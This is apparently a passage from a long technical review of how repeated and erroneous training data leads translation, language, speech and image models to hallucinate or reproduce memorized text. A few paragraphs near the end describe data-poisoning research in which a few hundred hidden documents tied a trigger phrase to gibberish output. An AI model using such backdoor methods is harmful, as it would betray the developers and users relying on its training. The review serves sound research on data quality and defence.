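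The result for repeated targets most closely resembles Whisper's subtitle credits. Each of the 21 targets appeared with 1,000 unrelated inputs. Training raised the target's probability each time, and the simplest way to fit such data is to make the target more probable whatever the input. When given a German sentence it had never seen, about an unpleasant situation to be avoided in future, the model output "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

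This happened to 8 of 21 sentences while the ordinary test score fell by only 0.4, probably because the sources in the bad pairs came from a different corpus than those in the good pairs. The sentence about the unpleasant situation resembles that other corpus. For German text of this style, the model had seen almost nothing but bad targets, and each of the 21 stock sentences accounted for about 5% of them. The ordinary test set came from the same corpus as the good pairs, so the bad pairs had little effect on it. Raunak and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, but it fits how noise that depends on the input should behave. It would also explain why the model with all-different bad pairs failed on 7 of these sentences, though without a recurring output.

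Repeated sources lead to looping for another reason. When one sentence has 1,000 unrelated targets, no single target fits. A well-fitted model gives each next word a probability that matches its frequency in those targets, so the most probable word is nearly always a common one. Decoding then strings common words together, as in "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades". Raunak and colleagues suggest that such data makes the text-generating part of the model unstable, but they leave closer analysis to future work. The model had seen these 21 sentences in training, so the result doesn't show that it would loop on new ones. Silent audio with thousands of different subtitles is similar, though, because every silence is nearly the same input.

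The model trained on fixed bad pairs memorized them completely. It scored 100 BLEU against the bad targets but only 0.39 against correct translations of the same sentences. The model trained without bad pairs scored 20.59 against those correct translations. The damage seems to have been limited to these sentences, since the ordinary test score did not fall.

Three of the four models trained with bad pairs scored slightly higher on the ordinary test than the model trained without them, so a developer who chose by test score would have picked the one that loops.

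Raunak and colleagues also estimated how strongly models had memorized pairs already in the corpus, by comparing models trained with and without each pair. They then put common words, one at a time, in front of the pair's source. For 51 of the 100 most memorized pairs, at least one of these words made the model output something entirely different. This happened for one of 100 randomly chosen pairs. When they counted only exact matches as memorization, the difference was smaller, at 8 pairs against 4. So a small change to the source of a memorized pair can make the model mistranslate it, even if the pair's target is correct.

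The corpus also contained natural errors. For example, the German for "and we had no idea where he was" was paired with the target "it looks like the technological problem is solved". This pair had a memorization score of 0.08, while the most memorized pairs reached 0.94. This is only one example, but it fits the theory that models mostly ignore errors that occur once.

### Hallucinations without added errors

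One objection is that 1,000 repetitions of 21 sentences don't resemble real data. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) avoided this problem in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* by adding no errors to their training data. They trained a German–English model on two thirds of a 5.8-million-pair corpus and had it translate 1.3 million cleaner sentences from the rest. Professional translators then checked 3,415 of the outputs, most of which automatic methods had flagged as suspicious. The translators found 294 hallucinations, of which 86 repeated words or phrases and 118 were unrelated to the source.

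Those 118 outputs contained only 44 different texts, so the model used some of them for several sources. It translated a sentence about moving into a hotel room and opening the windows as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". It translated another, about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm, as a statement that the hotel was in the centre of Stockholm near the station.

This supports part of what Raunak and colleagues found, since detached outputs recur across inputs in a model trained on ordinary data. But only 4 of the 44 texts were exact copies of a training target, so searching the training data for the exact outputs would have missed the other 40. Those 40 contained long passages that were frequent in the training data, which suggests that the model assembled them from boilerplate.

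### How errors grow through generated data

Developers often train translation models on text generated by other models. In knowledge distillation, a smaller student model learns from a large teacher model's translations of source sentences. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary target-language text into the source language, and developers use the resulting pairs to train a model in the forward direction. In both methods, the errors that one model makes regularly become part of another model's training data.

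Raunak and colleagues used an automatic detector that flagged an output if it was among the 1% least similar to its source and either repeated itself in a loop or was identical to the output for another source. The original 160,000 pairs contained 41 such cases. The number rose to 120 when the model trained without added errors retranslated the German side, and to 688 when the model trained on repeated targets did. With the other three models, it was between 119 and 136. These German sentences came from the good pairs, so the stock targets had spread to inputs that had correct translations in the original data.

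When each model back-translated a million English sentences, the detector flagged 7,280 outputs from the model trained on repeated targets and 5,009 from the one trained on bad pairs that were all different. It flagged 3 from the model trained on repeated sources and 12 from the one trained on fixed pairs. These counts are rough because the detector missed much of the looping text and could flag at most 1% of the outputs, or 10,000. Before applying that limit, it found about 176,000 outputs from the repeated-target model that were shared between different source sentences, although some may have been acceptable translations of similar sentences.

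Raunak and colleagues predicted that the errors would carry over to students trained on the generated data, but they did not train any. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students without adding errors to the data. For each of five translation directions, they trained a teacher on 12 to 48 million pairs, a student on the teacher's translations, and a baseline model the same size as the student on the original data.

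The students translated better than the baselines on average, which is why developers use distillation. But they also produced looping text 31% more often, though the difference varied widely between languages and there was no increase from Polish to English. Detached outputs that recurred for at least five sources were 13.8% more frequent. Among the training targets that a model reproduced exactly, the share it could complete from at most three quarters of the source was 57% higher in students than in baselines. For example, given only the Polish for "representation of Trinidad and Tobago", one student output "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". The increase is surprising because the students had seen, on average, only the 18% of original targets that the teacher had reproduced.

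On pairs with low-quality targets, however, the students translated better than both the baselines and the teachers. This makes sense if a teacher's translations leave out many one-off errors but keep the regular ones.

Dankers and Raunak reduced this growth by training the teacher for another 200 steps on half a million pairs that it already translated confidently and almost exactly. Its students then looped 59% less often, with little change in BLEU. The same extra training on random pairs did not reduce looping.

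*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports that SMaLL100, a widely used multilingual model trained by distillation, produced toxic hallucinations that were copies of its teacher's. The link between the two models is hard to doubt, but the claim that the text came from the teacher's training data is inferred from the outputs.

### Untranslated copies

Untranslated copies, in which the target repeats the source, have the largest measured effect on translation of any bad training pairs. They are common on partly translated websites. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn compared them with other errors by adding different amounts of each to a clean German–English corpus, on which a model scored 27.2 BLEU. Adding as many shuffled pairs as there were clean pairs lowered the score by 1.9 points, while adding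 copies of German sentences equal to just 5% of the clean corpus lowered it by 9.6. With copies equal to 20% of the clean corpus, or one sixth of the training data, the score fell to 5.6 and 60% of the outputs were identical to the source.

Adding English sentences with identical English targets lowered the score by at most half a point. The model never had to translate English, so a habit of copying it would not show. An older kind of system, which assembled translations from counts of matching phrases, lost only 2.9 points when trained on as much copied German as clean data, and it almost never returned an exact copy. Evidently, errors that ruin one type of model can do little harm to another.

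Shuffled pairs can also do harm in some settings. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (2024) replaced half of a small English–Sinhala corpus with simulated misaligned pairs. Training on the mixed corpus scored 18.0 or 14.2, depending on how the researchers made the pairs, while training on the clean half alone scored 20.8.

Translation systems usually decode with beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial outputs at each step. With a beam size (k) of 1, the system always takes the most probable next piece of text. A larger beam finds more probable outputs, but developers had noticed that it often made translations worse. While studying this problem, Ott and colleagues plotted many outputs by probability and BLEU and found a cluster with very high probability and almost no overlap with the human translation. In these outputs, the model had copied the English sentence nearly unchanged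 instead of translating it into French.

"Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation" reports that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in two training sets were copies, defined as pairs whose source and target shared at least half of their words. Copies made up 2.6% of the English–French model's output at a beam size of 1, 2.9% at 5, 3.2% at 10 and 3.5% at 20. To test the effect of copies in training data, the researchers took a smaller corpus without copies, replaced a known share of the targets with their sources, and trained models on the result. With 1% copies, the score at beam size 20 dropped by 3.3 BLEU. With 10%, the score more than halved at every beam size except 1.

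### Why the most probable output favors fixed strings

When a model chooses a label from a fixed list, a wrong answer normally has to be more common than the right one in the training data before the model prefers it. In machine translation, copies of the source sentence dominated the output when they made up only one sixth of the data, because a sentence has many correct translations and the probability is split among them.

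Suppose a sentence has 500 good translations and a perfectly trained model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over them, so each gets about 0.2%. If the remaining 1% goes to a single fixed string, that string is about five times as probable as any one translation. Randomly sampling from the model would produce a good translation 99% of the time, but decoding that finds the most probable output would return the fixed string every time. An untranslated copy counts as a fixed string because each source sentence has only one exact copy.

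Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, treat the general case. With N equally probable good outputs and M equally probable bad strings, a bad string becomes the most probable output when the total share of bad targets exceeds:

M/(N + M)

The limit on noise is the familiar 50% when there is one good output and one bad one. With 20 good translations and 10 bad strings, it falls to one third. For the abstract of a scientific paper, if it could be written in 2¹⁰⁰ ways and there were still 10 bad strings, the limit would be about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. No realistic amount of cleaning would bring the noise in a web dataset below that.

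Real translations aren't equally probable, and a short sentence may have one obvious translation that is much more probable than a fixed string. If the argument is right, the problem should therefore be worse for longer and more open-ended inputs. Yoshida and colleagues found this pattern for another fixed string, the empty output. They searched exhaustively for the single most probable output of several models. For a Chinese–English translation model, that output was empty for 57.7% of sentences. It was empty more often for longer sentences, even though the probability of the empty output fell with length, because the probability of each individual translation fell faster.

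The most probable output of the language model LLaMA-7B was empty for 70.7% of prompts, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained further on full answers. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, the most probable output of the first version was instead a placeholder meaning "no output", presumably left over in its training data. When the researchers set the length of the translation model's output, its most probable outputs were nearly always fluent. So the model could produce good translations, but it gave the fixed string a higher probability.

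Translation systems seldom return an empty translation because ordinary decoding doesn't search exhaustively. Whether beam search finds a copy of the source depends on the probability of each successive word, which Ott and colleagues measured in their model. The first copied word had a very low probability, roughly equal to the proportion of copies in the training data. After about three copied words, further copying was almost certain, because a French output that begins with several words of the English source is nearly always a copy.

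An invented example shows how this works. Suppose each word of a 20-word translation has a probability of 70%, given the words before it. The whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. A copy of the source sentence starts with a word at 1% and continues with 19 words at 99%, which gives about 0.83%, ten times as much. With a beam size of 1, decoding picks the 70% word first and drops the copy. With a beam size of 20, the first word of the copy probably stays in the beam. Each later word then lowers the probability of the translations much more than that of the copy, so the copy ends up ranked first.

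A larger beam is thus better at finding probable outputs, which is the purpose of beam search. Speech recognizers such as Whisper can also use beam search, but this effect should be weaker for them because a recording usually has far fewer correct transcripts than a sentence has correct translations.

Ott and colleagues also tested whether decoding exaggerates differences in frequency in general. They picked ten words and replaced each occurrence in the training data with one of two substitutes, at a chosen ratio. Outputs sampled at random from the model closely matched that ratio, but beam search used the more common substitute too often.

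### Changing the decoding rule

If the trouble comes from picking the single most probable output, a different selection rule might avoid it without changing the model. Müller and Sennrich (2021) tested one such rule, minimum Bayes risk decoding, in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*. The method draws a pool of outputs, 100 in most of their experiments, at random according to the model's probabilities. It then compares each output with all the others, using a measure of shared character sequences, and returns the one with the highest average similarity.

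Suppose 10 of the 100 outputs are copies of the source and the rest are translations. Suppose also that the average similarity is 0.5 between two translations, 0.1 between a translation and a copy, and 1 between two copies. A translation then has an average score of 0.46 and a copy 0.19, so a translation is chosen. With these invented values, copies would have to make up about 31% of the pool before one was chosen. Good translations now raise each other's scores instead of competing as separate strings.

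Müller and Sennrich trained models on data in which they had replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the targets with copies of the source sentences. With about 10% copies, beam search with a beam size of 5 returned copies for around 50% of sentences, while minimum Bayes risk decoding did so for less than 10%. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored much higher than beam search, by more than 10 BLEU for Arabic to German. With few copies, the two methods did about equally well.

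The training data and the model were the same in both cases, so the difference between 50% and less than 10% came from decoding. Müller and Sennrich conclude that beam search is "at least partially to blame" for a failure that people usually attribute to the model or its training. That seems right. Without copies in the training data, beam search would have had nothing to amplify, but the model learned from the data to copy in about a tenth of cases, and beam search raised this to half. Bad data was therefore a cause of the failure, but it seems to leave most of it unexplained. This also means that how often a bad output appears is not a reliable estimate of the share of bad pairs in a dataset.

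Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 suspicious translations, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the model, and kept the one that a quality-scoring program rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, so the model could usually translate these sentences. Translations unrelated to the source were the hardest to fix.

Changing the decoding rule can't fix every problem caused by bad training pairs. Müller and Sennrich call their setting artificial because developers can easily remove exact copies from a dataset. On clean, familiar text, minimum Bayes risk decoding did not beat beam search. If a model assigns nearly all its probability to one bad target, as it did for the fixed pairs in Raunak and colleagues' experiments, any decoding rule will return that target.

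Random draws also have a weakness that beam search lacks. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a dataset of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A randomly drawn story would contain about ten errors, whereas the most probable story would contain none, because the correct spelling is the most probable one for every word. Picking the most probable output removes scattered errors but favors repeated ones.

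### Language models as translators

Random errors in training pairs seem to matter less to large language models, perhaps because these models learn a great deal about languages before they are trained to translate. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced up to 40% of the targets in English–French training pairs with unrelated sentences. Llama-2-7B's score fell from 51.95 BLEU to 50.37. The smaller Qwen2-0.5B fell from 44.80 to 42.68, and the much older GPT-2, which could hardly translate even without the added errors, fell from 5.08 to 1.84.

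The same experiment included a task in which models judged whether a review was positive or negative. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced Qwen2's accuracy from 94% to 58%. Every mislabeled positive review gets the same wrong label, whereas unrelated translations differ each time. The correct label was still in the majority, so the decision rule for noisy labels would have predicted a smaller drop.

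Regular errors, by contrast, can teach a model a general rule. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, found that 32 good pairs were enough to make Llama-2-7B a competent translator in 11 directions. They then trained it on English sentences with German targets that a program had translated word by word. Asked to translate a German sentence meaning "I honestly find that very annoying" into English, the model produced "The find I honestly said very annoying". It also translated Chinese into English word by word, although its training pairs contained no Chinese and no English targets. Harm was already measurable with 32 of the word-by-word pairs.

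Word-by-word targets in Hausa, a West African language in which Llama-2 has very little proficiency, did less damage. Zhu, Chen and colleagues think the model's Hausa was too weak for it to learn to imitate the flaw. If so, proficiency in a language can make a model more vulnerable to regular errors in that language. Flawed source text also did much less harm than flawed targets.

One of their results is a reason to be careful about diagnosing causes from outputs. When all the targets in the training pairs were English, the model often returned the source unchanged if asked to translate from English into another language. The pairs were fine, but the model had apparently learned that the task was to write English. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) records a similar output from LLaMAX3 Alpaca, which returned the English sentence "Warm in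 winter and cool in summer, Fen said." unchanged as its German translation. This could be explained by untranslated copies in the training data, or by the model having learned the wrong task.

Language models also produce unwanted text that older translation systems did not. *TransClean* (2026) surveys 12 models and 22 language pairs for added explanations and output in the wrong language. The added explanations probably come more from training as chat assistants than from misaligned pairs. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) notes that the extra text is often partly related to the source, which makes it harder to detect than a repetitive loop. Loops still made up 60% to 80% of the hallucinations in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025). Which sentences triggered hallucinations depended heavily on the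 target language. Of 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations in Chinese, at most 19 did so in any other language tested.

Language models still invent entire passages when translating languages with little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes translations involving Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, in which models often invented the output for a whole set of medical conversations. Many of the inventions had religious themes, and a few were built around one key word from the source. The training data is a plausible origin, since religious texts are among the few that exist in translation for many small languages, but the study examined only outputs, not the training data.

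## How repeated text becomes memorized output

C4, a large collection of English web pages for training language models, contains one 61-word passage of bad wedding advice 61,036 times, even though its makers tried to remove repeated paragraphs. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues describe this finding in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). Other repeated text varies slightly between copies, such as flight advertisements in which a program has changed the city names.

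A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Each extra copy of a passage therefore adds a training example with the same input and target, like the fixed pairs that Raunak and colleagues' translation model memorized. The repeated passage may be correct boilerplate, such as a licence notice, that is unwanted only when a model adds it to unrelated text.

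### Copies and the chance of reproduction

Lee and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained one on the original C4 dataset, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated strings of 50 or more tokens. To find the repeated strings, they joined the dataset into one long text and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. This put repeated strings next to each other, so a single pass through the sorted list could find them.

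Three language models each generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. For the model trained on the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. This share was 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.14% for the one trained without repeated strings instead. Neither of these two models was worse than the first at predicting text from other sources.

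Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's tendency to reproduce a text depends on the number of copies in its training data. They took sequences that occur between 2 and about 900 times in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection, and prompted GPT-Neo models trained on it with the beginning of each sequence. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, choosing the most probable token at each step, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The memorized share rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 8 copies to 80 adds about as many percentage points as going from 80 to 800.

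A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of memorized sequences by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Carlini and colleagues also gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number series and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Good guessing therefore explains some of the apparent memorization, but not most of it.

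The number of copies has an even larger effect when a model writes freely. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generate a sequence with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. A model that only matched the frequencies in its data would generate it 10 times as often.

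One reason for such a steep increase may be that the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so a modest gain on each token makes the whole passage much more likely. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives each next token of a 50-token passage a probability of 80%. It then completes the whole passage about once in 70,000 attempts. If more copies raise the probability per token to 92%, it completes the passage about once in 65 attempts, roughly 1,000 times as often.

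The relation between copies and memorization is less regular in some models than in others. Carlini and colleagues also tested T5 models, which learn by filling gaps in a text. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size memorized 53.6%. T5 models were also more likely to memorize sequences with 138 to 158 copies than those with 159 to 196. Most of the sequences in the lower range consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

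Copies are also hard to count because some are inexact. Carlini and colleagues tested the models from Lee and colleagues' study and found that removing repeated strings had cut memorization from 3.6% to 1.2% for sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but had not helped for sequences with more than about 100. They suspect that the cleaning missed near-duplicates. *Mosaic Memory*, a 2024 study that *Merlin* (2026) summarizes, supports this explanation. It estimates that an inexact copy contributes about 80% as much to memorization as an exact one.

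Near-copies can also go unnoticed when they are in different parts of a dataset. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that a European multilingual model could partly reproduce 51 of the 965 training documents checked. One of the 51, a long medical instruction text in Estonian, appeared three times in the Estonian data and twice in the translation data, and the model was also trained on translations of it into other languages.

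### Measurements on newer models

In most trained models, nobody can tell whether a passage was memorized because it was frequent or because it was simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the two by choosing the number of copies at random. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into a web corpus between 0 and 256 times and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on it. The larger model gave Wikipedia passages a measurably higher probability after 4 copies, but reproduced them word for word noticeably more often only after 16. With 16 copies of a biography, the model supplied missing personal details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography.

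This experiment also helps to interpret a well-known result about novels. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, though models reproduce little of many other books. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a short snippet from the opening is enough to make the model generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The experiment suggests that the number of copies and long quotations online matters more than fame itself, which could also have an effect because other texts discuss famous books. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, their small model memorized both about equally well, and their larger one memorized the popular ones slightly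 better. Meta has not published the data needed to confirm this explanation.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the outputs of three models with their complete training data. The largest was OLMo 3 32B, an openly documented model with 6 trillion tokens of training data. When OLMo 3 was given no prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from that data. The researchers inspected 100 of these matches, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. For Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text, about half were licences and code.

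Ordinary prompts produced far less copying. Depending on the model and corpus, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained a long match after everyday sentences, and 1.4% to 2.8% did after sentences that resembled the training data. The models often continued the latter with boilerplate from the same genre, such as an open-access licence notice after an academic sentence. This pattern resembles a mild form of structured noise.

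The long matches usually began with a string that appears many times in the training data. For OLMo 3, the median was between 18 and 71 copies, depending on the setting. Repetition doesn't explain every match, however. A long passage that occurs exactly once in the training data appeared in 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs, though some of these passages may have close variants there. Barmina and colleagues tested only models without chat training, so their rates may not apply to commercial assistants.

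### Duplicated images

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, also copy training images. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions from a LAION collection and compared each output with the training images. Some outputs were clear copies, and others reused only a background. None of these outputs matched the image its caption came from, so a caption can apparently trigger a copy of a different image.

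*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a more targeted search on the same model, which had trained on 160 million images. Earlier work had found that duplicated examples were orders of magnitude more likely to be memorized, so the researchers looked for near-duplicates in the training data and used their captions as prompts. They recovered close copies of training images. Because the search concentrated on duplicated images, its results are a poor measure of how much duplication affects memorization.

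In a controlled experiment, *From Modes to Memories* (2026) compares two models trained on the same small photographs, except that one was trained on 64 of them many times. Of 50,000 images this model generated, 16,605, or about a third, were copies of one of the 64. However, the duplicates may also have made up a large part of its training data, since some of the photographs appeared 800 times.

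The same experiment gives an idea of what memorization looks like inside such a model. The researchers repeatedly applied the model to an image at a fixed noise level. Duplicated images stayed the same, while images the model had seen once or never gradually turned into something else. Having many copies rather than a few made surprisingly little difference to how much noise a duplicated image could withstand. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) adds that a model can memorize the duplicated part of its training set and still produce new images from the rest.

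Near-duplicate images can also lead to memorized output. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", outputs that reproduce a training image except for some part of it. Even systems trained on deduplicated data generated them. Comparing whole images can miss such copies, so Webster had to mask the part that varies. Watermarks are a related case, in which the repeated part covers only a corner of otherwise different pictures.

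### Whether the share or the number of bad documents matters

Adding more good data may reduce the harm from repeated copies of a bad passage. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts, with the same numbers of copies, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, the model trained on the larger corpus memorized the inserted texts less well. Timing also mattered. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had left almost no trace by the end, while texts in the last quarter were memorized better than those spread over the whole run. More good data between the copies evidently gives a model more opportunity to forget them.

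*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports an experiment on deliberate sabotage that seems to show the opposite. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. In each dataset they hid a few documents that linked a particular phrase to meaningless output, then checked whether the phrase made the finished model write gibberish.

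The attempt succeeded at every model size with 250 such documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the necessary share fell by a factor of more than 20 while the number stayed the same. Training the two smaller model sizes on half or twice the usual amount of clean data made little difference, so the result does not depend only on larger models learning faster.

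The two studies measured different things. Souly and colleagues taught models one simple reaction to a phrase that hardly occurred anywhere else, so nearly all the training targets for that phrase were bad, however much unrelated text the dataset contained. Wei and colleagues inserted thousands of different, detailed texts and tested how well the model retained each one. It seems plausible that a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a single simple rule and then keeps it, but loses details when other material takes up more of the training.

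Accidental errors differ from sabotage in two ways. First, similar inputs usually also appear with correct targets. Silence also occurs with empty transcripts, and product photographs also occur with accurate captions. The model's behavior then depends on the share of bad targets among similar inputs, as in the theory of noisy labels. Second, accidental errors multiply as a dataset grows. Ten times as much subtitled video contains roughly ten times as many subtitle credits, so a developer who halves their share while collecting ten times as much data ends up with five times as many of them. When an input almost always has a bad target, the number of bad examples predicts the model's behavior better than their share of the dataset, and 0.001% of a web-scale dataset can be enough for the model to learn the error.

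It is less clear how long such a reaction lasts. Souly and colleagues found in a related experiment that further training on clean text slowly weakened it, but they did not test whether it survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. Clean data can also strengthen a hidden reaction. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can happen when the added clean examples are of the same kind but lack the trigger, provided there are enough bad examples.

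### A nonsense phrase from a 1959 paper

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, but an accidental error whose history is unusually well documented. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a scientific paper in 2022 and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud. Magazinov found it in several more papers. He suggested that it came from a 1959 article, which Gizmodo reports was about bacterial cell walls. The article was printed in two columns, with "vegetative" directly opposite "electron microscopy", so software that reads straight across the page would join them.

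The phrase seems to have arisen a second time through mistranslation from Persian, according to ZME Science. Most of the papers that Magazinov flagged had authors from Iran. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a translator can easily turn "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, into the nonsensical "vegetative electron microscopy".

Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian institute that studies automated decision-making, then tested whether language models had learned the phrase. They entered snippets of the original papers and looked at how each model continued them. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. Based on what is known about the models' training data, the researchers consider Common Crawl the most likely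 source.

The difference between older and newer models is good evidence that the phrase entered through the training data. But a prompt taken from the original papers mainly tests whether a model has memorized those papers. A model could pass this test and still never use the phrase when helping someone write a new article. The phrase can also enter a paper through the mistranslation, without a language model. The last step, in which models put the phrase back into the scientific literature, is therefore the least certain.

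Removing the phrase from future training data would be awkward. In an article reposted by Information for Practice, the researchers point out that a simple keyword filter would also delete legitimate references to the phrase. Their own explanation of the error is one such reference. A filter also works only for phrases that somebody has already noticed.

### Spam in a model's vocabulary

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, but they can often read the vocabulary, which is the model's list of tokens. Developers usually build it by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the two neighboring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. A whole phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in that sample, so the vocabulary is a rough record of which strings were common in the sample.

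*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examines the Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models. Many are phrases from pornography and gambling websites, and others have no obvious meaning outside spam. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) finds similar tokens in samples of known Chinese corpora, including snapshots of Common Crawl from 2021 to 2026. In one corpus, a phrase meaning "tonight's Macau special number draw" appeared often enough to become a token. This makes web spam a convincing explanation for such tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary.

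*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* reports that GPT cannot understand these tokens, even though they belong to its own vocabulary, so their presence doesn't show that the models learned to write spam. One possible reason is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from a dirtier sample than the text it later used for training, so the model rarely saw these tokens. The vocabulary is therefore strong evidence about the first sample but weaker evidence about the training data. Heavy repetition in that sample may have left the model with phrases it can barely use, rather than phrases it memorized.

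### Why models need some memorization

Memorization is also how a model learns a fact that appears only once. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued this in 2020, in work that Kandpal and colleagues cite. Real data has a long tail of rare cases, many of which occur only once in the training set. A model can't distinguish the correct examples among these from the errors. If rare cases together make up a sizeable part of the data the model later processes, it performs better by memorizing them all, including the errors.

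Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 statements about rare facts, each appearing once, and 50 of them are wrong. A model that memorizes them all gives 950 right answers and repeats 50 errors, while a model that learns nothing from statements that appear only once avoids the errors but also misses the 950 correct facts. The rule that a model learns the most common label for each input leads to the same conclusion, because an input that appears once has only one label. Any model that is good at recalling rare facts will therefore also repeat some isolated errors.

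This is a stronger argument against suppressing memorization in general than against removing repeats. Deduplication leaves one copy of each passage, so facts that appeared only once remain. It could still keep a model from learning facts that require several exposures. Lee and colleagues did not test this, though they warn that models rely on memorization to answer factual questions without looking anything up. They also point out that source credits often recur across documents. A program that deletes repeated strings could remove the credit and leave the text, so the model would learn the content but not where it came from.

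Despite these concerns, nearly all larger language models with well-documented training data had used some deduplication by 2022, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022). The measured drawbacks of deduplication are small and hard to interpret. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on a more thoroughly deduplicated version of C4 were worse at predicting held-out text. But that text came from the ordinary version of C4, which still contains duplicates, so the test favored models trained on them. Developers also repeat good data on purpose, but only a limited number of times. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites a model whose progress stalled early when its developers repeated mathematical data for about ten rounds.

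Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can keep the facts without the repeated wording. They trained additional models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. These models could supply personal details, and at high repetition the larger one recalled them from a name alone more accurately than the model that had seen exact copies. However, training on paraphrased exam questions did not help a model answer the originals. At least for biographical facts, models seem to learn more from varied wording than from verbatim repetition, and deduplication mostly leaves such variation in place. It also leaves in place any error that appears in different words on many websites.

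## Invented text in speech recognition and stray sounds in voice models

Subtitle credits are also repeated text. Outsiders cannot search Whisper's training data for them, but Whisper's developers described how they built the dataset, in enough detail for readers to work out which steps a credit could get past.

### How a credit could survive Whisper's filters

Radford and colleagues began with audio that had transcripts on the web, and found that many of the transcripts were poor. Their first filter targeted transcripts made by other speech recognizers, whose style they did not want Whisper to copy. Such transcripts often lack commas, question marks or paragraph breaks, or are entirely in capitals or lower case, so simple rules can detect them. Human-made film subtitles pass this filter with the subtitler's credit included. The filter may even have raised the share of credits in the data,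 since speech recognizers don't add them.

The next check compared the language of the audio with the language of the transcript. If the two differed, the developers dropped the pair unless the transcript was in English. They used those pairs as examples of translation into English. A German credit at the end of a German film passes this check because the languages match. The check also introduced a regular error. The dataset supposedly contained 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish. Most of this was English speech, paired with English captions, that the language detector had misclassified as Welsh. Whisper's translations from Welsh scored only 13 BLEU, far below what so much data should have produced.

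The developers also removed near-duplicate transcripts. They probably compared whole transcripts, in which case this would not have removed credits either, because the dialogue before the credit differs from film to film.

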